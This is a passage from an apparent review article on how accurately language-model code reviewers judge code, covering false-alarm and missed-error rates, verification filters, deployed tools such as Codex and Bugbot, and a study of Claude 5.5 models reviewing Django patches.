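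Neither prompt helped in every case. On MBPP, the obligations prompt raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 36% to 52%, and the comparison prompt raised Gemini's from 34% to 38%. The new prompts changed the wording, the order and the fix request together, so any of these could explain the gain. All the code in that study was correct, so the better scores could also mean that the critics had become more lenient and would have missed more bugs.

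A separate group found similarly high rejection rates with its own prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the 164 correct HumanEval solutions and asked for a verdict and, where needed, corrected code. GPT-4o rejected 58% of the solutions and Gemini 33%. On 492 programs written by older coding assistants, about half of them wrong, GPT-4o again leaned towards rejecting correct code, while Gemini leaned towards accepting faulty code.

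### The reasons critics gave

Occasionally a critic rejected code and then explained why it was fine. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare explanations with verdicts, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of them, it had rejected the code but given an explanation that favored it. Gemini usually did the opposite, accepting the code while describing a fault in 88% of its 147 contradictions. GPT-4o raised more than 1,000 false alarms under the two longer prompts, far more than its few contradictions, so nearly all of its mistaken rejections came with an argument against the code.

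Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such arguments, from all five critics, into twelve categories by the main reason given. The table illustrates eight of the categories with invented complaints about a single task, returning the average of the numbers in a list that are greater than 10, or 0 if there are none. The imagined code is correct. It collects the numbers above 10, adds them up and divides by how many there are.

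| Category | Share of mistaken rejections | Invented example of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The code divides by the length of the whole list. (It does not.) |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code should count repeated numbers only once. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code skips the last number in the list. (It does not.) |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code leaves out the number 10, which should be included. |
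| Assumed input type | Not given | The numbers might arrive as text, and the comparison would then fail. |
| Performance nitpick | Not given | The code goes through the numbers twice when once would do. |
| Readability nitpick | Not given | The variable name "x" tells the reader nothing. |
| Precision worry | Not given | Adding decimals can leave a tiny error in the last digit. |

The remaining categories are far-fetched edge cases, imagined crashes, vague complaints and a catch-all. These and the last four categories in the table make up only 12.8% of the mistaken rejections. Nitpicks about speed and readability were rare, which does not support the common belief that AI reviewers are mainly fussy about style.

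Reports of logic or boundary errors in correct code are false statements about what the code does, so at least three in five of these false alarms were hallucinated flaws. The critics that Shen and colleagues tested were newer and could run the code, and they invented almost no flaws.

The 48.2% figure for "logic error" is less precise than it looks, because the category covers any broad claim that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no input that would demonstrate the failure. A critic that has misread the task will conclude that the logic is wrong, so the category may include some misreadings. The same four reasons were the most common for all five models, though in different proportions. Llama, for instance, accounted for 217 of the 589 added requirements.

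Jin and Chen also examined the reasons critics gave when they rightly rejected buggy code. Under the full prompt, GPT-4o's explanation matched the recorded type of bug 59% of the time on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP, and it nearly always matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output. The lower match rates for bug type probably exaggerate how often the critic misunderstood the bug. In their printed example, a critic reviewing the digit counter correctly states that the loop stops at 12 and should continue to 0. The answer still counts as a mismatch because the critic calls the defect missing logic and the benchmark labels it a wrong value.

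### Running the critic's fix

When a critic supplies a fix, its rejection of the code can be tested. If the original code is faulty and the fix is good, some input should make the original fail and the fix succeed. Jin and Chen used this idea to build a safeguard called the *fix-guided verification filter*, which can overrule a rejection.

The filter starts when the critic rejects a function and offers a replacement. It runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

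- If both versions pass and produce the same outputs on the extra tests, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the replacement fails, the critic has broken working code, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the replacement passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be asking too much. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the critic judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

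If the critic rejected the averaging function for going through the numbers twice, its replacement would make one pass and return identical answers, so the filter would discard the rejection.

False alarms fell sharply for all five critics, measured against the second run of the full prompt:

| Critic | HumanEval: before | HumanEval: after | MBPP: before | MBPP: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 88.7% | 40.0% |
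| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 61.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 90.8% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 74.1% | 43.5% |

Missed errors rose slightly because the filter accepted a few buggy programs that passed the tests. The average rate rose from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval and barely changed on MBPP. On QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow, it rose from 14.5% to 16.5%.

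These results overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because the benchmark's tests also define which programs count as correct. A correct solution passes them by definition, so a filter that used only those tests would overturn every false alarm, and a developer who had such tests could run them without consulting a critic. The false alarms that remained presumably come mostly from GPT-4o's extra tests, some of which must have failed correct code. Critics that only read code are most useful where good tests do not exist, and there the filter would have to rely on the model-written tests alone. Jin and Chen report only the combined effect of the two sets of tests.

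Cihan and colleagues' results support the idea that unnecessary fixes are usually harmless rewrites. GPT-4o rejected 58% of the correct HumanEval solutions but returned code that failed the tests for only 10% of all correct solutions, so at least four in five of its unnecessary fixes still worked. For Gemini, which rejected 33% and broke 12%, the share is at least three in five.

### Precision with a better producer

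Half of Jin and Chen's programs are buggy by design, which makes a critic's precision look high. With the full prompt on HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99.4% of the bugs and rejected 36.0% of the correct code, so 73% of its rejections were right.

Suppose instead that the critic reviewed 1,000 functions from a producer with a 10% error rate. It would reject 99 of the 100 wrong functions and 324 of the 900 correct ones, so it would be right in 23% of conflicts. The critic would be right in most conflicts only if the producer erred more than 27% of the time. Asking the critic for only a verdict would raise its precision at the 10% error rate to 29%. The filter would raise precision more, from 19% to 55% on the second run's figures, as long as the producer's code came with tests as good as the benchmark's.

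### Newer models and narrower questions

The critics in both studies are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, and GPT-4o is from 2024. The tasks are also much simpler than ordinary code review, because each is a single function with no surrounding project to understand. Simple tasks might produce fewer false alarms, but a short description also leaves more for a critic to fill in.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, also had models judge code by reading it, but found the opposite error. They gave 14 models 500 small C programs, half of them faulty. The correct answers came from formal verification tools. Each question was about one precisely defined property, such as whether the program always terminates or ever misuses memory. Most models wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the sound programs, but four missed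 more than half of the faults. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 1.7% of the sound programs and missed 8.0% of the faults. At those rates, if 10% of a producer's programs were faulty, 86% of the model's flags would be correct.

In one of the faulty programs, a loop keeps subtracting 2 from a whole number until it reaches exactly 0. If the number is odd, it goes from 1 to the largest value the computer can store, which is also odd, so the loop runs forever. Mistral Large 3 identified the jump but concluded that the number must eventually reach 0. A model sorted the 1,069 missed faults by cause and classed 27% as cases like this one, in which the critic identified the fault and then argued that it was harmless.

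Better models explain only part of this reversal. Mistral's models, whatever their size, found just 41 to 51% of the faults in C, although Mistral Small had readily rejected correct Python. Opus 4.7 raised false alarms about nine times as often when Kim and colleagues used it to check citations. An exact question leaves a critic little room to add a requirement or misread the task, and those two errors made up a quarter of the false alarms in Python.

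However, a loosely worded task does not always make a critic reject too much. Shen and colleagues tested Claude 5.5 reviewers that worked from ordinary bug reports, and at every setting the reviewers wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected.

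## Code reviewers in daily use

Jin and Chen could score their critics because every function came with tests. On a working software project, a critic reviews a *pull request*, a set of changes proposed for the shared code, and often no test can show whether its objections are right. OpenAI's Codex reviewer works under these conditions. Trębacz and colleagues trained it as part of two coding models from late 2025, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI ran it on every internal pull request.

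A single pull request can receive both correct and mistaken comments, so studies of these tools usually count individual comments. Precision is then the share of comments that are correct. Recall, the usual name for the detection rate, is the share of known problems that the comments identify.

### When a comment is worth posting

The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use to value a comment also shows how sure the reviewer must be before posting one. Write p for the chance that a finding is right, S for what the fix would save, V for the cost of checking it and F for the damage a false alarm does. A comment is worth posting when

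pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, which is the same as p > (V + F) / (S + F).

The more harm a bug would do, the less confidence a reviewer needs to flag it. For example, a comment might take 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm might do harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes.

| What the fix would save | How likely the comment must be to be right |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5% |
| 1 hour | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
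| 5 minutes | Never worth posting |

In the last row, checking the comment takes more effort than the fix saves, so even a comment that is certainly right does more harm than good. A reviewer should therefore leave out many true but trivial points.

Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment on familiar code looked wrong, and it took an hour of digging to find that Codex was right. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers who see AI comments on pull requests they review, and 89% said they check whether the comments are valid.

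OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall for higher precision because it reasoned that developers bypass a noisy reviewer. The balance depends partly on instructions. A model told to share as many findings as possible catches more real bugs but raises more false alarms than one told to report only critical and certain findings. Teams can set their own guidelines. The software company Atlassian also raised precision and lowered recall when it filtered its reviewer's comments by category.

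Under this policy, developers never see the doubtful findings, some of which are real bugs, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the code is correct than it seems. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

OpenAI uses a different kind of checker when it trains models to write code. That checker can be over-sensitive, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer has to read its output. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one checker for both purposes. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may start writing overly cautious or stylised code.

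### When Codex reviews its own code

OpenAI had experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, shown only the changed lines (the *diff*), identified many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further. The ratings are uncertain, since Trębacz said even these engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

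CriticGPT's standard version always raised at least one objection, but the Codex reviewer often leaves no comment. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people.

The seven-point gap could have several causes. If Codex makes fewer errors than people do, the precision formula predicts that the same critic will be right less often about Codex's work. The reviewer may also misjudge Codex's code more often, or people may be less willing to revise an agent's pull request than their own. OpenAI does not report how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, a figure that would help separate these explanations.

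The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates of code changes as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work. But those rates cover only comments the reviewer made, so they leave out bugs that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

A second experiment tested directly for missed errors. OpenAI collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to look for them. The model found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. With every amount of computation tested, the model found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its recall fell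 faster on Codex's code as computation decreased.

This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger producers make errors that are harder to detect, although the effect would be the same if the producer and reviewer missed the same kinds of errors. The true detection rate is probably lower than the measured one, because the test includes only errors that the earlier review model raised.

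### What a code change shows

OpenAI's figures of 46% and 53% are only rough estimates of precision, because code authors ignore some correct comments and act on some mistaken ones. Such estimates also depend on what counts as acting on a comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* counted a comment as resolved when someone marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (April 2026) reports figures from Cursor, which makes the reviewer Bugbot. Cursor had a language model judge whether the author had dealt with each comment by the time of the merge.

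| Reviewer | Thread marked as resolved | Problem dealt with before merging (Cursor's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot leads on one measure and trails Cursor by more than 30 points on the other. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole reversal, because the two studies also used different projects. Neither column measures the share of comments that were right.

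Zhao does read it that way. When Bugbot left its trial phase in 2025, authors resolved 52% of the bugs it reported, which Zhao takes to mean that the rest were false positives. The replies to unresolved comments suggest otherwise. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, researchers sorted 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had answered an unresolved comment:

- In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked the thread.
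- In 112, the developer said that the code was intentional.
- In 67, the developer called the comment incorrect.
- In 25, the developer agreed or saw some value in the suggestion but put it off.
- In 19, the developer acknowledged the point but kept the code as an acceptable trade-off.

The other discussions included open questions, requests for someone else to make the fix, and 12 cases in which the code already handled the problem. Cursor's measure would count most of the 114 accepted comments as resolved, because it is based on the final code. It would still count the postponed fixes and the trade-offs as unresolved, and so against the critic. Developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so nobody knows why they didn't resolve most of them.

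The 112 intentional cases are the hardest to score. In 64 of them, the code followed project constraints that the tool had no access to. The critic may have described the code correctly but been wrong to recommend a change.

Convenience also affects whether developers act on a comment. In the same study, people accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those without one. Applying an edit takes less effort than evaluating it. Since early 2026, Bugbot has also been able to send an agent to write the fix, and Cursor reports that developers merge over 35% of these fixes. Each merge records a person's approval of another model's work, but that approval may have taken only a click.

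Even a change to the right line may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. A developer reformats the line, which makes the review comment look outdated, and later adds a check that stops negative numbers but lets zero through. Alenezi built artificial revision histories of small Python programs to test a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. The rule misclassified 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. This shows how badly the rule can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the rule fails on real projects.

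These errors matter more when a company tunes its reviewer to developers' reactions. Bugbot now turns downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments into rules for later reviews. This should reduce irrelevant comments, but it may also suppress correct objections that developers dislike or find hard to check.

Engineers can test a code reviewer on past failures without relying on anyone's reaction to its comments. OpenAI describes how engineers at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to real incidents and had Codex review them. Each incident shows that something was wrong with the change, so the test measures missed errors well. It cannot measure false alarms, because it includes no harmless pull requests.

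### Other makers' figures from 2026

Other companies' figures look better than OpenAI's, largely because they measure different things. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. High precision is plausible because several agents look for bugs and the system then checks their findings to remove false alarms. But the figure leaves out any wrong findings that nobody marked. In Lin and colleagues' study of CodeRabbit, developers rejected more than half of the comments they answered, but those rejections were only about 5% of all its comments.

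Anthropic also reports that 54% of its pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced the tool. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* puts the figure at 71% for Copilot, with an average of about five comments per review. These figures don't measure how often the comments are correct.

Cursor has published the longest record of change, for its reviewer Bugbot. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that 40 experiments raised the tool's resolution rate from 52% to over 70% between July 2025 and January 2026. The number of bugs it reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7 over the same period. If Bugbot had only become more selective, it would have reported fewer bugs, so it probably got better at telling real problems from imagined ones.

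Qodo, another maker of review tools, reports that precision on its own test set rose from 0.80 to 0.82 when it replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6. Independent researchers have published much lower figures, partly because they define a false comment differently.

### Three definitions of a false comment

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had asked for substantial changes. The other half were "clean", meaning reviewers had asked for none and the researchers had found no later fix for a missed bug. A model compared each tool's comments with the changes people had requested, and any comment that matched none of them counted as a false alarm.

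In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 100 pull requests. GPT-5.2 then labeled each comment "confirmed" if it matched a human reviewer's, "plausible" if it was accurate but new, or "fabricated" if it made a false claim or referred to code that the reviewing model had not seen.

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Atlassian in which people compared 143 AI review comments with the changed code. A comment counted as hallucinated if the diff failed to support even one of its claims. In the paper's example, a change makes a program fetch a user's record without waiting for the result. The critic warns of an attack on database queries, although the diff contains no query.

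| Study | Comments counted as false | Is a valid comment that human reviewers never made an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 83% for the tool with the highest precision in the main comparison | Yes |
| Kumar | 19% to 42%, depending on the model | No, if it concerns code the model was shown |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | 22% | No, if the diff supports every claim in it |

The 83% comes from PR-Review, a tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made about 1,320 comments, of which 1,101 matched no human request. If a third of those were valid points that the reviewers had missed or not bothered to raise, precision would rise from 17% to 44%. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) avoids this problem by counting as useful a constructive comment about something other than the known bug.

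Missing human comments cannot fully explain these results. Zeng and colleagues' published rates imply that PR-Review commented almost as often when experienced reviewers were satisfied with a pull request (about 1.30 comments each) as when they wanted changes (about 1.34). GPT-5, the newest model in the study, identified 36% of the requested changes, compared with Gemini's 23%, but its precision was slightly lower.

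Zeng and colleagues sorted 100 of the 1,101 false alarms by hand, choosing ones about how the code behaves:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Ignored the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated any large change as a risk | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Did not know the project's conventions | 13% |
| Objected to a deliberate departure from usual practice | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

In one case from the largest group, the tool warned that a line would crash if a variable held the wrong type of data, although the same set of changes guaranteed the right type. In Jin and Chen's study, by contrast, critics often misdescribed short functions they could see in full. The vague comments, such as requests to "verify" new logic, contain no false claims, but they take up time and identify no flaw. The scheme has no category for valid comments that people had missed, so it cannot show how many of the 1,101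 were really the critic's mistakes.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models over several rounds of review and found two other causes. Models reported optional improvements as defects, and they raised problems again after the author had fixed them.

Kumar's rates are closer to a count of hallucinated flaws, but they have weaknesses too. The instructions asked each model for four to six issues per pull request, which may have led it to invent some when it had found fewer. The judge was also a model. Its labels matched a blind check in 83% of 30 cases and a second model's labels in 79% of 127 cases. GPT-4o had the lowest fabrication rate, at 19%, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only slightly higher than GPT-4o's, at 23%, and it found 30% of the problems that people had raised, compared with 22% for GPT-4o.

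Under Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' definition, a critic may also count as hallucinating when it correctly says that a change will break a function in another file, because the diff does not show that function. The definition suits a reviewer that sees only the diff better than one that can search the repository.

The researchers also tested whether language models could detect hallucinated comments. The best method, using Gemini 3, scored 0.85 for both precision and recall against the human labels. They then applied the detectors to 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of the comments the detectors classified as sound, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, which the researchers describe as good alignment with developers' preferences.

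However, 66% of all 557 comments had a thumbs-up, so choosing comments at random would have done nearly as well. The detectors also classed 35% to 47% of the comments with a thumbs-up as hallucinated. Those comments may have been true but gone beyond the diff, or they may have been wrong but sounded convincing, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which.

### Combining several reviews

What a single review catches depends partly on chance. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times, only 27 of the requested changes appeared in all five runs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each pull request and merge them into one. Recall rose from 14% to 30%, while precision, inferred from the published scores, stayed near 17%. Adding critics raises false alarms if any one of them can reject the work, but here a final step could discard weak objections.

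An early version of Bugbot used voting for the same purpose. It reviewed each set of changes eight times, in a different order each time, and dropped any problem that only one pass reported. Suppose each pass has a 50% chance of reporting a certain real bug and a 5% chance of making a certain false complaint. If the passes err independently, at least two of the eight will report the real bug 96% of the time and make the false complaint 6% of the time. Passes by the same model probably share many misreadings, so the benefit is smaller, and voting doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

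### Access to the rest of the code

Studies disagree on whether showing the critic more code helps. Missing context caused nearly half of the false alarms that Zeng and colleagues examined, which suggests that it should, and OpenAI found that it did. But all eight of Kumar's models scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code and outlines of the tests than when it contained only the diff and a short summary. Kumar suggests that the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines.

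The two results are compatible because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of at most about 2,500 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and could not look anything up, while OpenAI's reviewer could search for what it needed and run the code to test a suspicion. Bugbot also improved most when Cursor let the model decide where to look. That version was too cautious at first, and Cursor had to encourage it to report more.

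Tools do not always help, though. Zeng and colleagues built a reviewer that could explore the repository and compared it with a simple prompt containing the diff. Exploring raised precision from 8% to 10% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 10% to 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old, and stronger ones may make better use of repository access. In CodeRabbit's own tests (*GPT-6 Astra review*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and up to 20% more in harder reviews that involved several files.

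## Claude 5.5 reviewers and patches that pass weak tests

Shen and colleagues tested critics that, like OpenAI's Codex reviewer, could explore and run the code, but hidden tests had already separated the correct patches from the wrong ones. The critics were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5. In November 2026, each reviewed the same 90 Django patches, all written by AI agents, at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. All 90 patches had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong.

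### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

The patches were solutions to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each task gives a coding agent a project and a problem description, usually a bug report, then grades the agent's patch with tests the agent cannot see. The project's developers wrote those tests as part of the original fix to confirm that it worked, and had no reason to anticipate how a different fix might fail. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark runs only the test files that changed along with the official fix, so it can miss damage a patch does elsewhere in the project.

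*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built stricter tests in two stages. First, a language model that could see the official fix wrote tests for the code around it, including lines that earlier tests had never reached. Next, a model wrote faulty variants of the official fix that still passed, and added tests to expose them. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed the original ones (2,184 of 11,041). The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

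One Django task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion, so they work for the password "secret" but fail if the settings store 123456 as a number. All 25 passed the original test because it used only a text password.

Shen and colleagues initially counted the patches that failed the stricter tests as wrong, which gave 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones. They later corrected 11 labels, which left 55 wrong and 35 correct.

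### How the reviews worked

The critic received the bug report and a copy of Django with the patch applied. It could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the official fix, the scoring tests or the agent's account of its work.

The critic's instructions allowed it to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. It could comment on style, security, speed or complexity, but not reject a patch for them. This leaves less room for the nitpicks and invented requirements that Jin and Chen found in read-only review.

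Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Opus typically produced about 1,100 tokens per review at low effort and 2,900 at high.

Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part of the study, meaning that they filed the hypotheses and analysis plan with a registry before the first review. They predicted that

- high effort would miss fewer errors than low effort;
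- medium effort would miss at most 15 percentage points more than high;
- medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high.

The first two predictions held, but the third failed because medium effort saved only 20%. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because the researchers never filed their plan for those models and replaced its hypotheses after seeing the data. The label corrections also depart from the registered plan.

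### Who was right in the conflicts

The critics wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. The last column of the table uses an assumed error rate of 16.7% for the producer.

| Critic | Effort | Missed errors (of 55) | False alarms (of 35) | Mean cost per review | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 | 53% |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 | 65% |
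| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 | 66% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 | 55% |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 | 48% |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 | 54% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 | 43% |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 | 27% |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 | 46% |

In the sample itself, 205 of the 232 rejections were right, or 88%, but only because most of the patches were wrong. The 16.7% is more realistic. It is the share of Django patches that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, in the public results for 39 agents. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, so it would produce

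167 × 29/55 ≈ 88 detected errors and 833 × 2/35 ≈ 48 false alarms,

which gives a precision of 88 / (88 + 48), or about 65%.

This figure is fragile because it depends on just two false alarms. One more would lower precision to 55%, and one fewer would raise it to 79%. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 35 is about 2% to 19%, and that range alone would put precision anywhere from 36% to 87%. The other settings had between two and seven false alarms, so small differences between them mean little.

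Ten of Sonnet's reviews and five of Haiku's gave verdicts that did not follow the required format. These count as rejections, which makes both models look better at rejecting wrong patches and worse at accepting correct ones.

The label corrections have a larger effect. Under the original labels, Opus at medium effort missed 33 of 60 errors and rejected 4 of 30 correct patches, for a precision of 40%. Whether Opus is right in most of its conflicts therefore depends on how Shen and colleagues relabeled 11 patches. They agreed on the rules before rescoring any patches, but applied them after the critics had given their verdicts.

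A software bug also led the researchers to drop three patches that failed the stricter tests. The three models later accepted these patches in all 27 reviews, although one of the patches was judged correct in the label check. Restoring the three patches would raise the missed-error rate for Opus at medium effort from 47% to 49%.

Although the critics missed many errors, the patches they accepted were more likely to be correct than the full set. In this example, 83.3% of patches would be correct with no reviewer, compared with 90.9% of those that Opus accepted at medium effort.

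### What more effort bought

Every model caught more errors at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught at low effort. It raised two false alarms at both levels. In OpenAI's tests of its Codex reviewer, by contrast, extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

At low effort, Opus sometimes hardly checked the patch. In 18 of its 90 reviews, it did no reasoning before answering. It accepted all 18 patches, of which 12 were correct and 6 were wrong. Accepting patches by default raises no false alarms, so its 6% false-alarm rate makes Opus look more discerning than it was.

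Most of the gain for Opus came between low and medium effort. Its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three of the 55 wrong patches. Sonnet gained more between medium and high than between low and medium, and so did Haiku once false alarms are counted. Haiku caught eight more errors at medium effort than at low, but raised five more false alarms. At high effort, it caught seven more errors than at medium and raised three fewer false alarms.

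*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) offers one possible explanation for Haiku's poor result at medium effort. It found that reasoning helps AI judges with tasks that need explicit checking, such as mathematics and code, but can hurt when the judge starts to consider irrelevant things. Haiku rejected two wrong patches for a reason other than the tested defect at low effort, and seven at medium effort. This fits the explanation, but with so few cases the increase could also be due to chance.

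A cheaper model at high effort can catch more errors than a stronger model at low effort. Haiku at high effort missed 51% of errors for less than a cent per review, while Opus at low effort missed 67% and cost more than five times as much. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge whether computer-using agents have completed their tasks. However, Haiku raised twice as many false alarms as Opus, so its precision was lower.

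The models also tended to miss the same errors. Opus at medium effort caught 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, and 22 of these were the same. If their catches had been independent, the overlap would have been about 14. Rejecting a patch whenever either model flagged it would catch 34 of the 55 wrong patches but produce between four and six false alarms. Precision would be between 42% and 52%, lower than with Opus alone.

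### Evidence from tests

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found the opposite imbalance in weaker critics. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on patches written by GPT-5.4. In the main comparisons, the critics read evidence the researchers had prepared instead of gathering their own. The reference standard was the benchmark's official tests.

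Organising the evidence made the critics stricter without making them better at telling good patches from bad. When GPT-4.1 reviewed a small set of patches using the changed code, the task's requirements and a list of unchecked possible omissions, it rejected 91% of the wrong patches and 86% of the acceptable ones.

Official test results helped much more. With them, five of the six critics caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms on a separate set of 122 patches, and two classified every patch correctly. As with Jin and Chen's filter, this is an upper limit, because the same tests defined which patches were correct.

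The researchers then tried a system that a team could use in practice. It looked for errors that the patch had introduced and generated new tests, keeping a test only if it failed on the code before the patch. If these checks were inconclusive, a critic decided. The system caught 76% of the errors in the GPT-5.4 patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. If 16.7% of patches were wrong, about 19% of its rejections would be correct. Most of its false alarms came from the cases left to the critic.

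The Claude reviewers had much lower false-alarm rates than those in the study by Guo and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The Claude models are newer, could investigate for themselves, and were told to ignore minor complaints. The wrong patches they reviewed were also harder to catch, because each had passed the official tests, whereas the wrong patches in the Guo study had failed them.

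### What the critics wrote

The Claude reviewers supported 216 of their 232 rejections with either a specific input and its output or a command they had run and its result. This may be why only one of their 27 false alarms described a defect that does not occur. Two others could not be verified from the available material.

The 18 objections to defects that the official fix shares count as false alarms only because that fix is the standard. For example, if both the patch and the official fix crash when a list is empty, the critic is right about the crash, but by the same reasoning it would have to reject the fix that Django's developers accepted. A developer might want to know about the crash and still merge the patch.

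The reviewers also had good reasons for most of their rejections of wrong patches. In 146 of the 205 rejections, they named the defect that made the patch wrong. In 23 they identified it in part, and in 36 they named something else. The coders separately checked 27 of the 205 rejections and judged that 24 reported a real defect within the scope of the bug report, including five of the 36 that had named something else.

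The critics also named the defect in 111 of their 290 mistaken acceptances and partly identified it in another 64. They raised no concern in 106. Haiku at high effort named the defect in 16 of the 28 wrong patches it accepted.

Adding these cases to the rejections gives a better idea of what the critics noticed. Opus at high effort named the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches but rejected only 22 of those.

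| Critic | Defect named, low effort | Defect named, high effort | Named and rejected, low effort | Named and rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 25 | 34 | 13 | 22 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 21 | 33 | 9 | 17 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that effort may work partly by changing the critic's decision about a defect it has already seen. These totals fit better with effort helping the critic find more defects, since the number of defects named but accepted did not fall for any model.

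An automatic gate that acts only on the verdict discards this information, while a person who reads the feedback might catch the error. However, nobody classified the feedback on the 288 accepted reviews of correct patches, so it is unknown how many similar-sounding but harmless concerns that person would have to read.

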